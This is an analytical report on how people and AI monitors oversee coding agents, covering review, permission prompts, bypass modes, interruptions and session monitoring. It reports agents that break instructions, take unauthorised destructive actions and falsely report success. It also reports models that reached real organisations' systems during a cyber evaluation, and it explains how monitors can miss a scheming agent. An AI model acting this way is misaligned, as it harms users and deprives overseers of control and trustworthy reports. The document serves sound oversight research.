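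Despite all this, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. That is only somewhat reassuring, because a revert happens only if someone notices a defect, traces it to a particular change and decides to remove that change instead of repairing it. An online shop that discovered its double-payment bug would probably add the missing check and keep the rest of the change. Suppose 2% of merged changes contain a serious defect and teams revert a tenth of those. If lighter review doubled the defect rate to 4%, reverts would rise from 0.2% to 0.4% of changes, and a shift towards safer kinds of work could easily hide that increase.

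He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied reverts per developer by 1.4 and all pull requests by 1.8, so reverts fell as a share of pull requests even though there were more bad changes to undo. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, by a factor of 2.6, but the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, though the researchers couldn't see whether the fix touched the same files. This evidence rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but not a moderate rise in the defects that reviewers miss.

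### Whether review is the bottleneck

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Three generations of tools together increased commits by 180% but increased releases, the numbered versions that a project publishes, by only 30%. The researchers attribute the gap to the human work that remains at later stages, including review.

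Their figures for each stage allow a rough test of that explanation. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and interactive agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
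| Releases | 10% | 20% |

If review were the main obstacle, most of the gain should disappear after a developer opens a pull request. With autocomplete, almost none does, since pull requests increase by 11% and releases by 10%. Most of the loss happens before there is anything to review. With agents, a large part of the gain does disappear after that point, so review could be responsible. But Demirer and colleagues counted pull requests opened, not merged, and they assumed the need for review in their model instead of measuring it. They can't separate the effect of review from that of testing, packaging or deciding what to publish. Releases are also an imprecise measure, because a team that publishes monthly makes twelve releases a year however many changes go into each.

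Merged pull requests per engineer rose 2.3-fold at He and colleagues' company, so review did not limit the increase to anything near 30%. The company achieved this by merging about a third of its changes without human review. Review clearly limits how much code people read, but whether it also limits how much a company ships depends on whether the company requires people to read changes before merging them.

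Insisting on human review might take less time than the word "bottleneck" implies. The median pull request at this company grew from 35 lines to 61. If every pull request were the median size, reading one developer's monthly output at 400 lines an hour would have taken about two hours in early 2025 and about seven in April 2026. The true figures are higher, because a few very large changes contain much of the code. A company could still choose to spend seven hours a month per developer on review, at least for the code where a defect would do the most damage.

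### What happens to agents' public pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found that 61% had no review of any kind. By their counts, only 16% had a review from a person.

In projects for which Duma and colleagues had data on both agents' and humans' pull requests, people reviewed 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore reflects which projects use agents heavily more than how reviewers treat agents' work. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on humans' pull requests. Someone can give such an instruction after reading the code closely, or after seeing only that a test has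 failed.

Human review coverage has since improved in public projects. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but only about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for human-written ones. The trend was the opposite at He and colleagues' company, where output was growing under a target.

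However, for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with an equivalent figure of about 22% for human authors. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. GitHub applies the stricter standard, excluding that developer's vote under its approval rule. The developer knows what the request was supposed to mean, so they may spot a misunderstanding that a colleague would miss, but they are less likely to notice that the request itself was a mistake.

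Whether code gets reviewed may depend as much on who submits it as on whether they used AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 2,135 public projects from organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a small number of prolific people probably caused it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", who run many agents, the review rate was below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use.

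Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests also merge several times faster than people's. Careless review produces both fast merges and high acceptance rates, so neither shows that the code is good. The gap in acceptance rates also depends on how agents and people are compared. For files that describe servers and networks, *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports that projects merged 87% of pull requests from agents whose involvement was undisclosed, against 79% from people. Depending on the statistical adjustments, the agents' rate ranged from 8.5 percentage points higher than people's to 4 points lower.

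The reasons for rejection show what reviewers use their power of refusal for. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected agent pull requests:

| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| Reviewers abandoned it | 38% |
| Problem with the pull request as a whole, such as duplicate work or an unwanted feature | 31% |
| Problem with the code, including failed tests | 22% |
| The agent didn't follow the reviewer's instructions | 2% |
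| No longer available to examine | 6% |

Other studies also find that code problems account for a minority of rejections, but their estimates differ. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes 36% of 353 rejections to the agent and finds no visible reason for another third. The share attributed to the agent was 24% for Cognition AI's Devin and 48% for OpenAI's Codex. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes only 4.4% of rejections to technical faults, in a sample of 92.

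So most rejections are decisions about what a project wants or has time for. A person could make many of those decisions from a plan, before the agent writes any code. However, these figures don't measure the share of bugs that reviewers catch, because a reviewer who finds a bug usually asks for a correction and then merges the corrected version.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

Experiments on warnings show that people stop paying attention to requests they see repeatedly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025, made by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests.

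Approvals rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second, and requests for changes fell from 11% to under 6%. Comments per review fell by about a fifth between people's earliest and latest reviews. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects went down, so the projects weren't becoming more lenient in general. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the size of the pull requests didn't explain the change either.

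Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved because, as they acknowledge, they had no measure of its quality. They argue that reviewers who had good reasons to trust agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely, whereas comments fell. However, reviewers comment partly to point out faults, so if the agents improved during 2025, equally careful reviewers would also have commented less. The phone experiment on app permissions is firmer evidence of habituation, because the dangerous permissions stayed the same throughout.

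Reviewers may give agents' code more attention than human-written code, even if that attention is declining. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review.

### Errors that look right

Agents usually write tidy code with sensible names and a confident description, and it often passes its tests, so reviewers see fewer of the clues that would lead them to look harder. About three quarters of the problems reviewers find in people's code concern readability and structure. Code without those problems can still have bugs, such as charging a customer the wrong amount.

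In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Some revisions were wrong. The experimenters varied the complexity of the code and whether the revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests that giving reviewers simpler code does more good than telling them an AI wrote it. The developers judged single revisions, so the experiment doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors in whole pull requests.

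*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a larger test in which 917 students worked with AI-generated code that sometimes contained planted bugs. About 90% of their sessions succeeded. But the students were solving small exercises, and the bugs were mostly local errors such as a wrong operator or number. A merge reviewer has to judge a larger change and may not know exactly what it is supposed to do.

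Large changes are harder to review. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that, in its sample, every pull request rejected for being too large came from an agent. Reviewers can reasonably reject a diff that nobody can follow, because the agent can easily divide the work. If they accepted it based on its description, they would be trusting the agent's account of its own work.

### What AI reviewers add

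An AI reviewer reads a diff and posts comments as a colleague would. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested several on 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of these bugs before the merge, and people had discovered the other half only afterwards. For each bug, the AI reviewer received the change that contained it, without being told there was one, and succeeded if one of its first five comments pointed out the bug.

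The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. In numbers of bugs:

| | Human reviewer caught | Human reviewer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer caught | 398 | 321 | 719 |
| AI reviewer missed | 102 | 179 | 281 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

An AI review would have caught almost two thirds of the bugs that people missed, and it cost about $3 and took ten minutes. The models have also improved quickly. A model from February 2026 caught 48% of all the bugs, and Opus 5 caught 72% in July.

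People still caught 102 of the 281 bugs that the AI reviewer missed, or 36%. In Anthropic's experiment on approving commands, the testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. A person therefore seems to contribute more after an automatic check at the merge than after one before each action. The 36% is probably too high, because Yang and colleagues included equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and bugs they had missed. If human reviewers really catch only one bug in five, the same detection rates imply that they would find about 12% of what the AI reviewer misses. Counting bugs that nobody has discovered would lower the figure further. The code changes date from as far back as 2015, so people wrote many of them before agents existed.

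Human reviewers were better at finding maintainability problems, while AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs and threats to reliability. But AI reviewers did worse on large diffs, and some of their failures came from relying on a misleading description or comment in the code. They also struggled when a bug wasn't visible in the diff. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where 23% of bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public projects.

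Spotting some errors takes knowledge that the code doesn't contain. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short functions and found that AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of them, depending on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five reviews, the AI commented on the sorting of the data and declared the method correct. The tests were tiny, but they fit the earlier example of several checks all missing the same misunderstanding. A person who knows the business rule can help most here, as can a written specification that states it.

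Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and they checked only whether one of the comments named the known bug. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports false alarms for a system in which AI agents write and review scientific code. The system's developers planted 65 defects and added 69 harmless changes as a control. Automatic tests stopped 18 of the defects, and the other 47 went to an AI reviewer. The model they chose as reviewer caught 46 of the 47, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 harmless changes. In most of those 40 cases, the reviewer identified a real weakness in the code or its tests.

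In this system, the agent that wrote the code revises and resubmits it when a reviewer objects, with a limit of five submissions, so a false alarm mostly wastes computing time. A false alarm rate this high would be intolerable if a person had to answer every objection, which is a good reason to let AI reviewers go first and have the agent deal with their comments before a person opens the diff.

It also keeps the AI reviewer's comments from steering the person. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews along with the code. They found more minor issues, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones or save time. A reviewer who starts from the AI's list will probably look hardest where the AI has already looked, so the two checks will miss more of the same defects.

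AI reviewers working alone have a poor record in public projects, though the reason isn't certain. According to *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45% of agents' pull requests when only AI reviewers had commented and 68% when only people had. Many of the AI comments were too vague to act on, but people may also have left AI to review the pull requests they never intended to merge.

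### Effects outside the diff

Merge review, whether by a person or an AI, comes too late to prevent harm that the agent did while working, such as emptying the shop's table of orders, but it can prevent damage that the code will do later. Suppose the agent's fix includes a script that reorganises the payments table when the new version goes live, deleting a column that the accounting system uses. The script is in the diff and hasn't touched the live data yet, so a reviewer who asks what will run at deployment can still stop it, although noticing the problem requires knowing about the accounting system. After deployment, reverting the merge would restore the old code but not the deleted column.

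## What usage records show about approvals, plans and interruptions

Companies that sell agents keep records of how users respond when an agent pauses for their input. Unlike participants in an experiment, these users are working on their own projects and have something to lose. But the records mostly show what users chose and rarely show whether the choice was right.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

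In its August 2026 article on auto mode, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. In March, it had put the figure at 93%. Users rejected the agent's plans much more often, 39% of the time.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through without reading. The rate can't show that by itself, because most requests are probably harmless. If 10 of every 10,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by its coding agent, Codex. Codex ran 9,280 of them within its sandbox without asking. The other 720 needed permission to go outside it, and an AI reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99%. A person who read all 720 carefully might have approved about as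 many. The experiment with planted commands, in which testers refused only 13.6% of them, is better evidence of careless clicking.

Refusals are just as hard to interpret. An approval rate of 97% means 300 refusals in 10,000 requests. If 10 of the requests are harmful and users catch 13.6% of those, only one or two of the 300 refusals prevent harm. In the rest, the user presumably wanted something done differently.

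Anthropic suggests that people may reject plans more often than commands because they read plans more carefully. Or people may change their minds about the task when they see the plan, in which case a rejection doesn't mean that anyone caught a danger.

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, recorded what developers ask for when they review plans. Sixteen people each planned one feature with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, and another with Waypoint, a tool that displays the plan's assumptions and decisions separately and lets the user comment on each. The researchers split the feedback into individual requests and comments:

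| What the developer wanted | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer presentation | 12 | 7 |
| An explanation | 11 | 17 |
| A change in how the agent was running the session | 8 | 2 |
| A correction or addition to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| A particular technical approach | 7 | 6 |
| Tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| More detail | 3 | 8 |
| Nothing (the developer endorsed part of the plan) | 0 | 8 |
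| Total | 54 | 83 |

In the ordinary plan mode, only 20 of the 54 requests concerned what the agent would build, how it would build it or how anyone would check it. Many of the others were meant to make the plan readable. The planned features were a recycle bin and a way to reorder lists in a bookmark manager, so the study can't show whether people would notice a dangerous step such as clearing the wrong database.

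Outright changes of mind seem too rare to explain a 39% rejection rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users mainly acted as "mind changers", who redirected the goal partway through, in at most 8% of sessions, and the share varied with how much of the code the agent wrote. Neither this figure nor the Waypoint study measures Claude Code's plan rejections directly, but together they suggest that people mostly use a plan to work out and state what they want. For example, one of Felder and colleagues' participants asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the bin for 30 days, a limit that the original request hadn't mentioned.

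Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, a study in which 24 people built spreadsheets with and without a plan mode. With plan mode, people stated more of their requirements by answering the agent's questions at the start and fewer by correcting the result afterwards. They preferred working this way, but their finished spreadsheets were not notably different.

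The 39% is also a share of plans, not tasks. If users send each plan back until they like it, they reject about two plans for every three they accept. Plans and commands also come from different work, because developers tend to ask for plans when a task is large or unfamiliar. Approval rates vary by tool as well. Felder and colleagues cite a system used at the software company Atlassian, where engineers approved 82% of plans. Users can also reject many plans without reading them closely. Six of the ten developers Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing them through.

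Agents later carried out all 32 plans from the Waypoint study without supervision, and also did the two tasks 16 times with no plan. Every version passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, so planning made no difference by that measure. But the tests missed some failures, such as one agent leaving out the web and mobile parts of its plan. Agents followed only 11 of the 18 requests that Felder and colleagues could trace from an ordinary plan to the result. With Waypoint, which tells the agent to record evidence for each item, they followed 31 of 33. Accepting a plan is therefore a poor substitute for checking the finished work, though the plan gives the merge reviewer a useful list to check against.

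The 39% shows that people take an active part in planning, but the 3% doesn't show the same for commands. The 39% doesn't measure how often people catch problems, and comparing the two percentages can't establish that plan approval prevents more harm than command approval.

### Switching the prompts off

Users can also remove the checkpoint by writing an allow-rule, which lets Claude Code run certain commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week.

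Many of these rules are broader than they look. A rule that permits every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python script, including one it has written itself. The shop's agent could write a three-line script that empties the orders table, and the harness would run it without asking anyone. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules like the one for Python, which are almost equivalent in practice. It doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all users or only of users with rules, so somewhere between a quarter and a half of all users have given the agent nearly unlimited permission.

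This happens with more than one company's product. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users within OpenAI also allowed every command that begins with "python". One user had set the harness to always allow a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its protections off.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode, which turns off all permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. No person approves the agent's actions in these sessions, though some may have run on isolated machines where an agent can do little damage.

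Bypass mode lowers the protection action approval gives in practice. Suppose harmful commands are equally common in all sessions, and people catch 13.6% of them when the harness prompts for approval. With a quarter of sessions in bypass mode, the overall catch rate is 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%. Allow-rules reduce it further, because the commands they cover run without a prompt.

The 97% approval rate is also more worrying because allow-rules should remove mostly routine requests, leaving a larger share that deserve a refusal. Yet the reported rate rose from 93% to 97% as these rules spread. Better agents or a difference in how Anthropic calculated the two figures could explain the rise, but there is no sign here that people who get fewer prompts examine the remaining ones more carefully.

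When a user enters auto mode, the harness suspends the broadest allow-rules so that the classifier can review the commands they would have let through. The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. Someone who returns to manual approval for a delicate job, so that they can check everything themselves, may therefore get less checking than before unless they also delete their old allow-rule for Python.

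### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. It measures interruptions per turn, where a turn is the agent's work from the user's message until the agent stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
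| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A beginner approves each step, so the agent rarely gets far enough in the wrong direction to need interrupting. An experienced user lets it run and interrupts it when something looks wrong. On this view, people who stop approving commands still supervise the agent, but through interruption, a checkpoint that takes no effort while the work is going well.

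The figures are also consistent with experienced users watching no more closely than beginners. When approvals are on, users can stop an unwanted command by refusing it, but without approvals they have to interrupt. Suppose that people interrupt only in automatic sessions, and that all sessions have about the same number of turns. Beginners then interrupt 25% of the turns in those sessions (5% divided by 20%), and experienced users about 22% (9% divided by 40%). The rise in interruptions would come entirely from the doubling of automatic sessions. Separate interruption rates for automatic and manual sessions would settle the matter, but Anthropic doesn't give them.

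Experience may not be the cause either. The study includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred from the start to let the agent run. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approvals.

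Baumann and colleagues provide an independent check on how often users interrupt agents, but not on how experience affects that rate. The Claude Code users they studied interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed steady over time. These developers volunteered their logs from public projects, so they may not be typical.

A count of interruptions overstates how often people catch a mistake. Anthropic used its Claude model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. In another 5%, the user changed the requirements. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about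 3 turns out of 100. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

Interruption works well for mistakes that develop slowly. A user who sees the agent editing the wrong part of the program can stop it before it wastes another twenty minutes. But a command that empties a table may finish before anyone has read it. The best time to step in is before the agent changes anything, and users often do. Baumann and colleagues found that presenting a plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only 0.1% of all actions. Some of these interruptions may be users rejecting the plan.

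Long turns also make it hard to keep watching an agent. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes, compared with under 25 minutes in late September. Vorwerck (2026) interviews Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website. Zhou runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, and he once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. People can't interrupt a mistake while they're asleep, so for work like this they have to rely on checking the plan and the merge.

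An agent can stop and ask a question without anyone watching it. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues, however, found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Either way, a question helps only when the agent knows it is unsure, and an agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy has no reason to ask.

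The February study also suggests that a more selective system might need few approval requests. Of almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A harness that asked a person only about those would make 8 requests per 1,000 actions, compared with 72 for Codex with manual approval in OpenAI's example. Both figures are rough guides, because another company's agents may do different work, and because Anthropic had a model classify each action from limited context and could not tell real actions from tests. A harness would also have to recognise irreversible actions before running them, but if it can, a person could read 8 requests far more carefully than 72.

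In the same data, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have some human involvement. Anthropic treats both figures as upper limits because the model often misclassified actions as having human involvement. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of actions) than on the simplest ones (87%).

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Approval rates and interruptions don't measure the damage that results from an agent's actions, so Anthropic tried to compare that damage directly. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production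 database.

Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of the sessions that the safety system had already flagged as suspicious, not of all sessions. Ordinary sessions are presumably much safer. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to calculate harm per session: how many sessions ran in each mode, how many the system flagged and how many harmful ones it missed.

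Users chose between the two modes themselves rather than being assigned at random, and some chose manual approval for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Zhou leaves auto mode when the agent reviews colleagues' pull requests for him.

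That choice could produce the whole gap. Suppose the two modes are equally safe, and that serious harm turns up in 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions. The difference then depends only on what people use each mode for:

| Mode | Flagged sessions on live systems | Other flagged sessions | Share with serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 59% | 41% | 6.3% |
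| Auto mode | 16% | 84% | 2.4% |

The shares could also differ because the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode. Suppose each mode has 60 seriously harmful sessions in every 100,000, and the system finds all of them. If it flags 950 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,500 in auto mode, the seriously harmful shares of flagged sessions are again 6.3% and 2.4%. This might happen if, for example, the system flagged sessions in which the classifier had blocked something.

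A third possibility is that nobody approved the harmful commands. Users in manual mode keep their broad allow-rules, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it excluded sessions in which such a rule let the command through. Part of the 6.3% may therefore reflect the lack of a checkpoint rather than careless review.

Selection effects could also bias the comparison in favour of manual approval. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code has worked nine times longer between interruptions since auto mode became the default. If auto-mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong, so a per-session comparison would make auto mode look worse than a per-action comparison would.

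The comparison gives some reason to doubt that manual approval, as people practise it, keeps serious harm rare, but it can't show how much safer auto mode is. The experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence of that difference, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. To measure harm in real work, a company could randomly assign consenting users to manual approval or auto mode, then grade a random sample of all their sessions.

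### When developers notice that the agent has gone wrong

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did, then made a second pass to discard those without clear evidence, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and found that 93% were genuine.

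The table shows what went wrong, separately for agents built into a code editor and agents in a terminal. An episode could count under more than one heading.

| What the agent did | Code editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 23% | 8% |
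| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 13% | 9% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 12% | 8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2% | 4% |

Developers often noticed the agent's mistakes only once they tried to use the result. One asked for pagination and then couldn't find the next-page button because the agent had built an endlessly scrolling page. Another asked the agent to verify that a feature was complete. The agent said all ten tasks were finished, and the developer replied that the program had crashed because a database column was missing. A plan could have exposed the misunderstanding about pagination, but only running the program would have exposed the missing column.

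This fits the timing that Baumann and colleagues found. Users interrupted about 4.5% of turns but objected after about 46% of their prompts, once the agent had finished responding. Correcting an agent therefore mostly means reading or trying what it produced and sending another message. (The two studies overlap, since an earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' data supplied 28% of Tang and colleagues' sessions.)

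Late correction usually did little harm. Tang and colleagues classified 90.5% of episodes as causing only wasted effort or lost trust, and 8.4% as causing easily reversed damage. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. These severity labels are less reliable than the identification of episodes, because the model's labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time. In a check on 500 sessions with a different model, the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%.

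The 11 severe cases mostly involved actions that nobody had authorised, such as publishing a release without confirmation or deleting uncommitted work. In one case, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent changed the Terraform files in a way that replaced the site's store of user accounts, destroying the existing data. The developer objected, then saw from an error message that the agent's next attempt would have deleted the store again. The original accounts were already lost when the developer objected, but someone who had read Terraform's list of planned changes could have seen the deletion coming.

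In 39% of the terminal episodes with system damage, the damage went beyond the code to the wider project or outside systems, for example through a deployment. The share was 14% for such episodes in a code editor. A merge reviewer would see little of this wider damage. The two groups also differ in their agents and tasks, so the terminal itself may not be the cause.

The logs showed a resolution for only 9.3% of episodes. In the rest, the problem may have persisted, or the developer may have fixed it or moved on without commenting. Among the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if a developer objected, so the 3% figure leaves out most mistakes that agents fixed on their own.

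Objections per message became less frequent over time, but a growing share of them concerned broken instructions and false reports of success rather than faulty code. If that continues, reviewers should spend less time looking for mistakes in the code and more time checking whether the agent stayed within its limits and did what its summary claims.

Every episode in the study begins with an objection from the developer, so the study can't show what share of mistakes developers catch. It leaves out the mistakes they overlooked, and mistakes that cause no visible trouble are the easiest to overlook. If the shop's agent had printed the database password in a shared log and then fixed the double payments, the developer would have closed the session without objecting. To find such a case, someone has to review the record after the work is done.

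## What reviews of finished agent sessions have found

A person can't closely read the thousands of session records that a large company's agents produce. In one test session that Anthropic investigated in 2026, the agent took 1,881 actions, which would take more than five hours to read at ten seconds each. Companies that review records on a large scale therefore have an AI model flag sessions with signs of trouble, and people then read some or all of the flagged sessions.

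Because harmful sessions are rare, a single round of screening can leave people with too much to read. Suppose that 100 of 10 million sessions are harmful, and that a fast model flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions are harmful. A slower model can then review the flagged sessions. If it keeps 81 of the 90 harmful ones and dismisses 99% of the false alarms, people have about 180 sessions to read, and nearly half of those are harmful. People won't read the other 19 harmful sessions, because one of the two models missed them.

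A company also has to decide which sessions the first model reads. With full screening, the model reads every session, so it misses a harmful one only if it fails to recognise the harm. Random sampling and sampling by risk need less computing, but they leave most sessions unread, so they can miss something that happened only once.

In August 2026, Anthropic described using a mix of these methods to monitor its internal agents. One monitor, which read both the agent's input and its response, covered 25% of the high-impact actions of common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest. After a second stage removed false alarms, roughly 50 sessions a week went to human reviewers. At half an hour each, reading them would take about 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job.

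### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that covers 99.9% of the coding traffic from agents inside the company. Most of the remainder comes from unusual or local setups. A model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, reads everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. The more severe cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

The monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site that summarised OpenAI's disclosure. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases, such as an agent that schemes coherently.

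A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read each one properly. The number doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, though, because many came from employees trying to provoke bad behaviour.

The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported as a problem and found others they hadn't reported. This is a good sign, but employees can report only what they notice, so their reports can't show how many less visible problems the monitor misses.

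The same doubt applies to the absence of top-level alerts. A scheming agent would presumably try to look normal, so these cases would be the hardest for a monitor to recognise. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might also share its blind spots. OpenAI has several monitors read each session, some of them older models, which helps to the extent that different models miss different things.

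OpenAI also found that its agents could be too eager to get around restrictions while working on a user's request, especially when the request unintentionally encouraged it. Someone who can compare thousands of sessions can see that this keeps happening and change the agent's training or instructions, while a developer who saw it once might blame a badly worded request.

A thirty-minute detection delay may be short enough to prevent any misuse of an exposed password, but it is far too long for a command that empties a database. OpenAI says a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they run. It would then do the same job as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

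### Incidents that nobody noticed for months

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen when nobody screens session records promptly. The sessions were capture-the-flag exercises, tests of hacking skill in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In three incidents, a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems.

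The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

The search took about a day, so almost all of the three-month delay came before anyone started looking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally done no more than an automated review of a sample afterwards.

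Random sampling was poorly suited to this problem. The three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched. A random sample would have needed about 15,400 runs, or 11% of the total, to have an even chance of including at least one of those six, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

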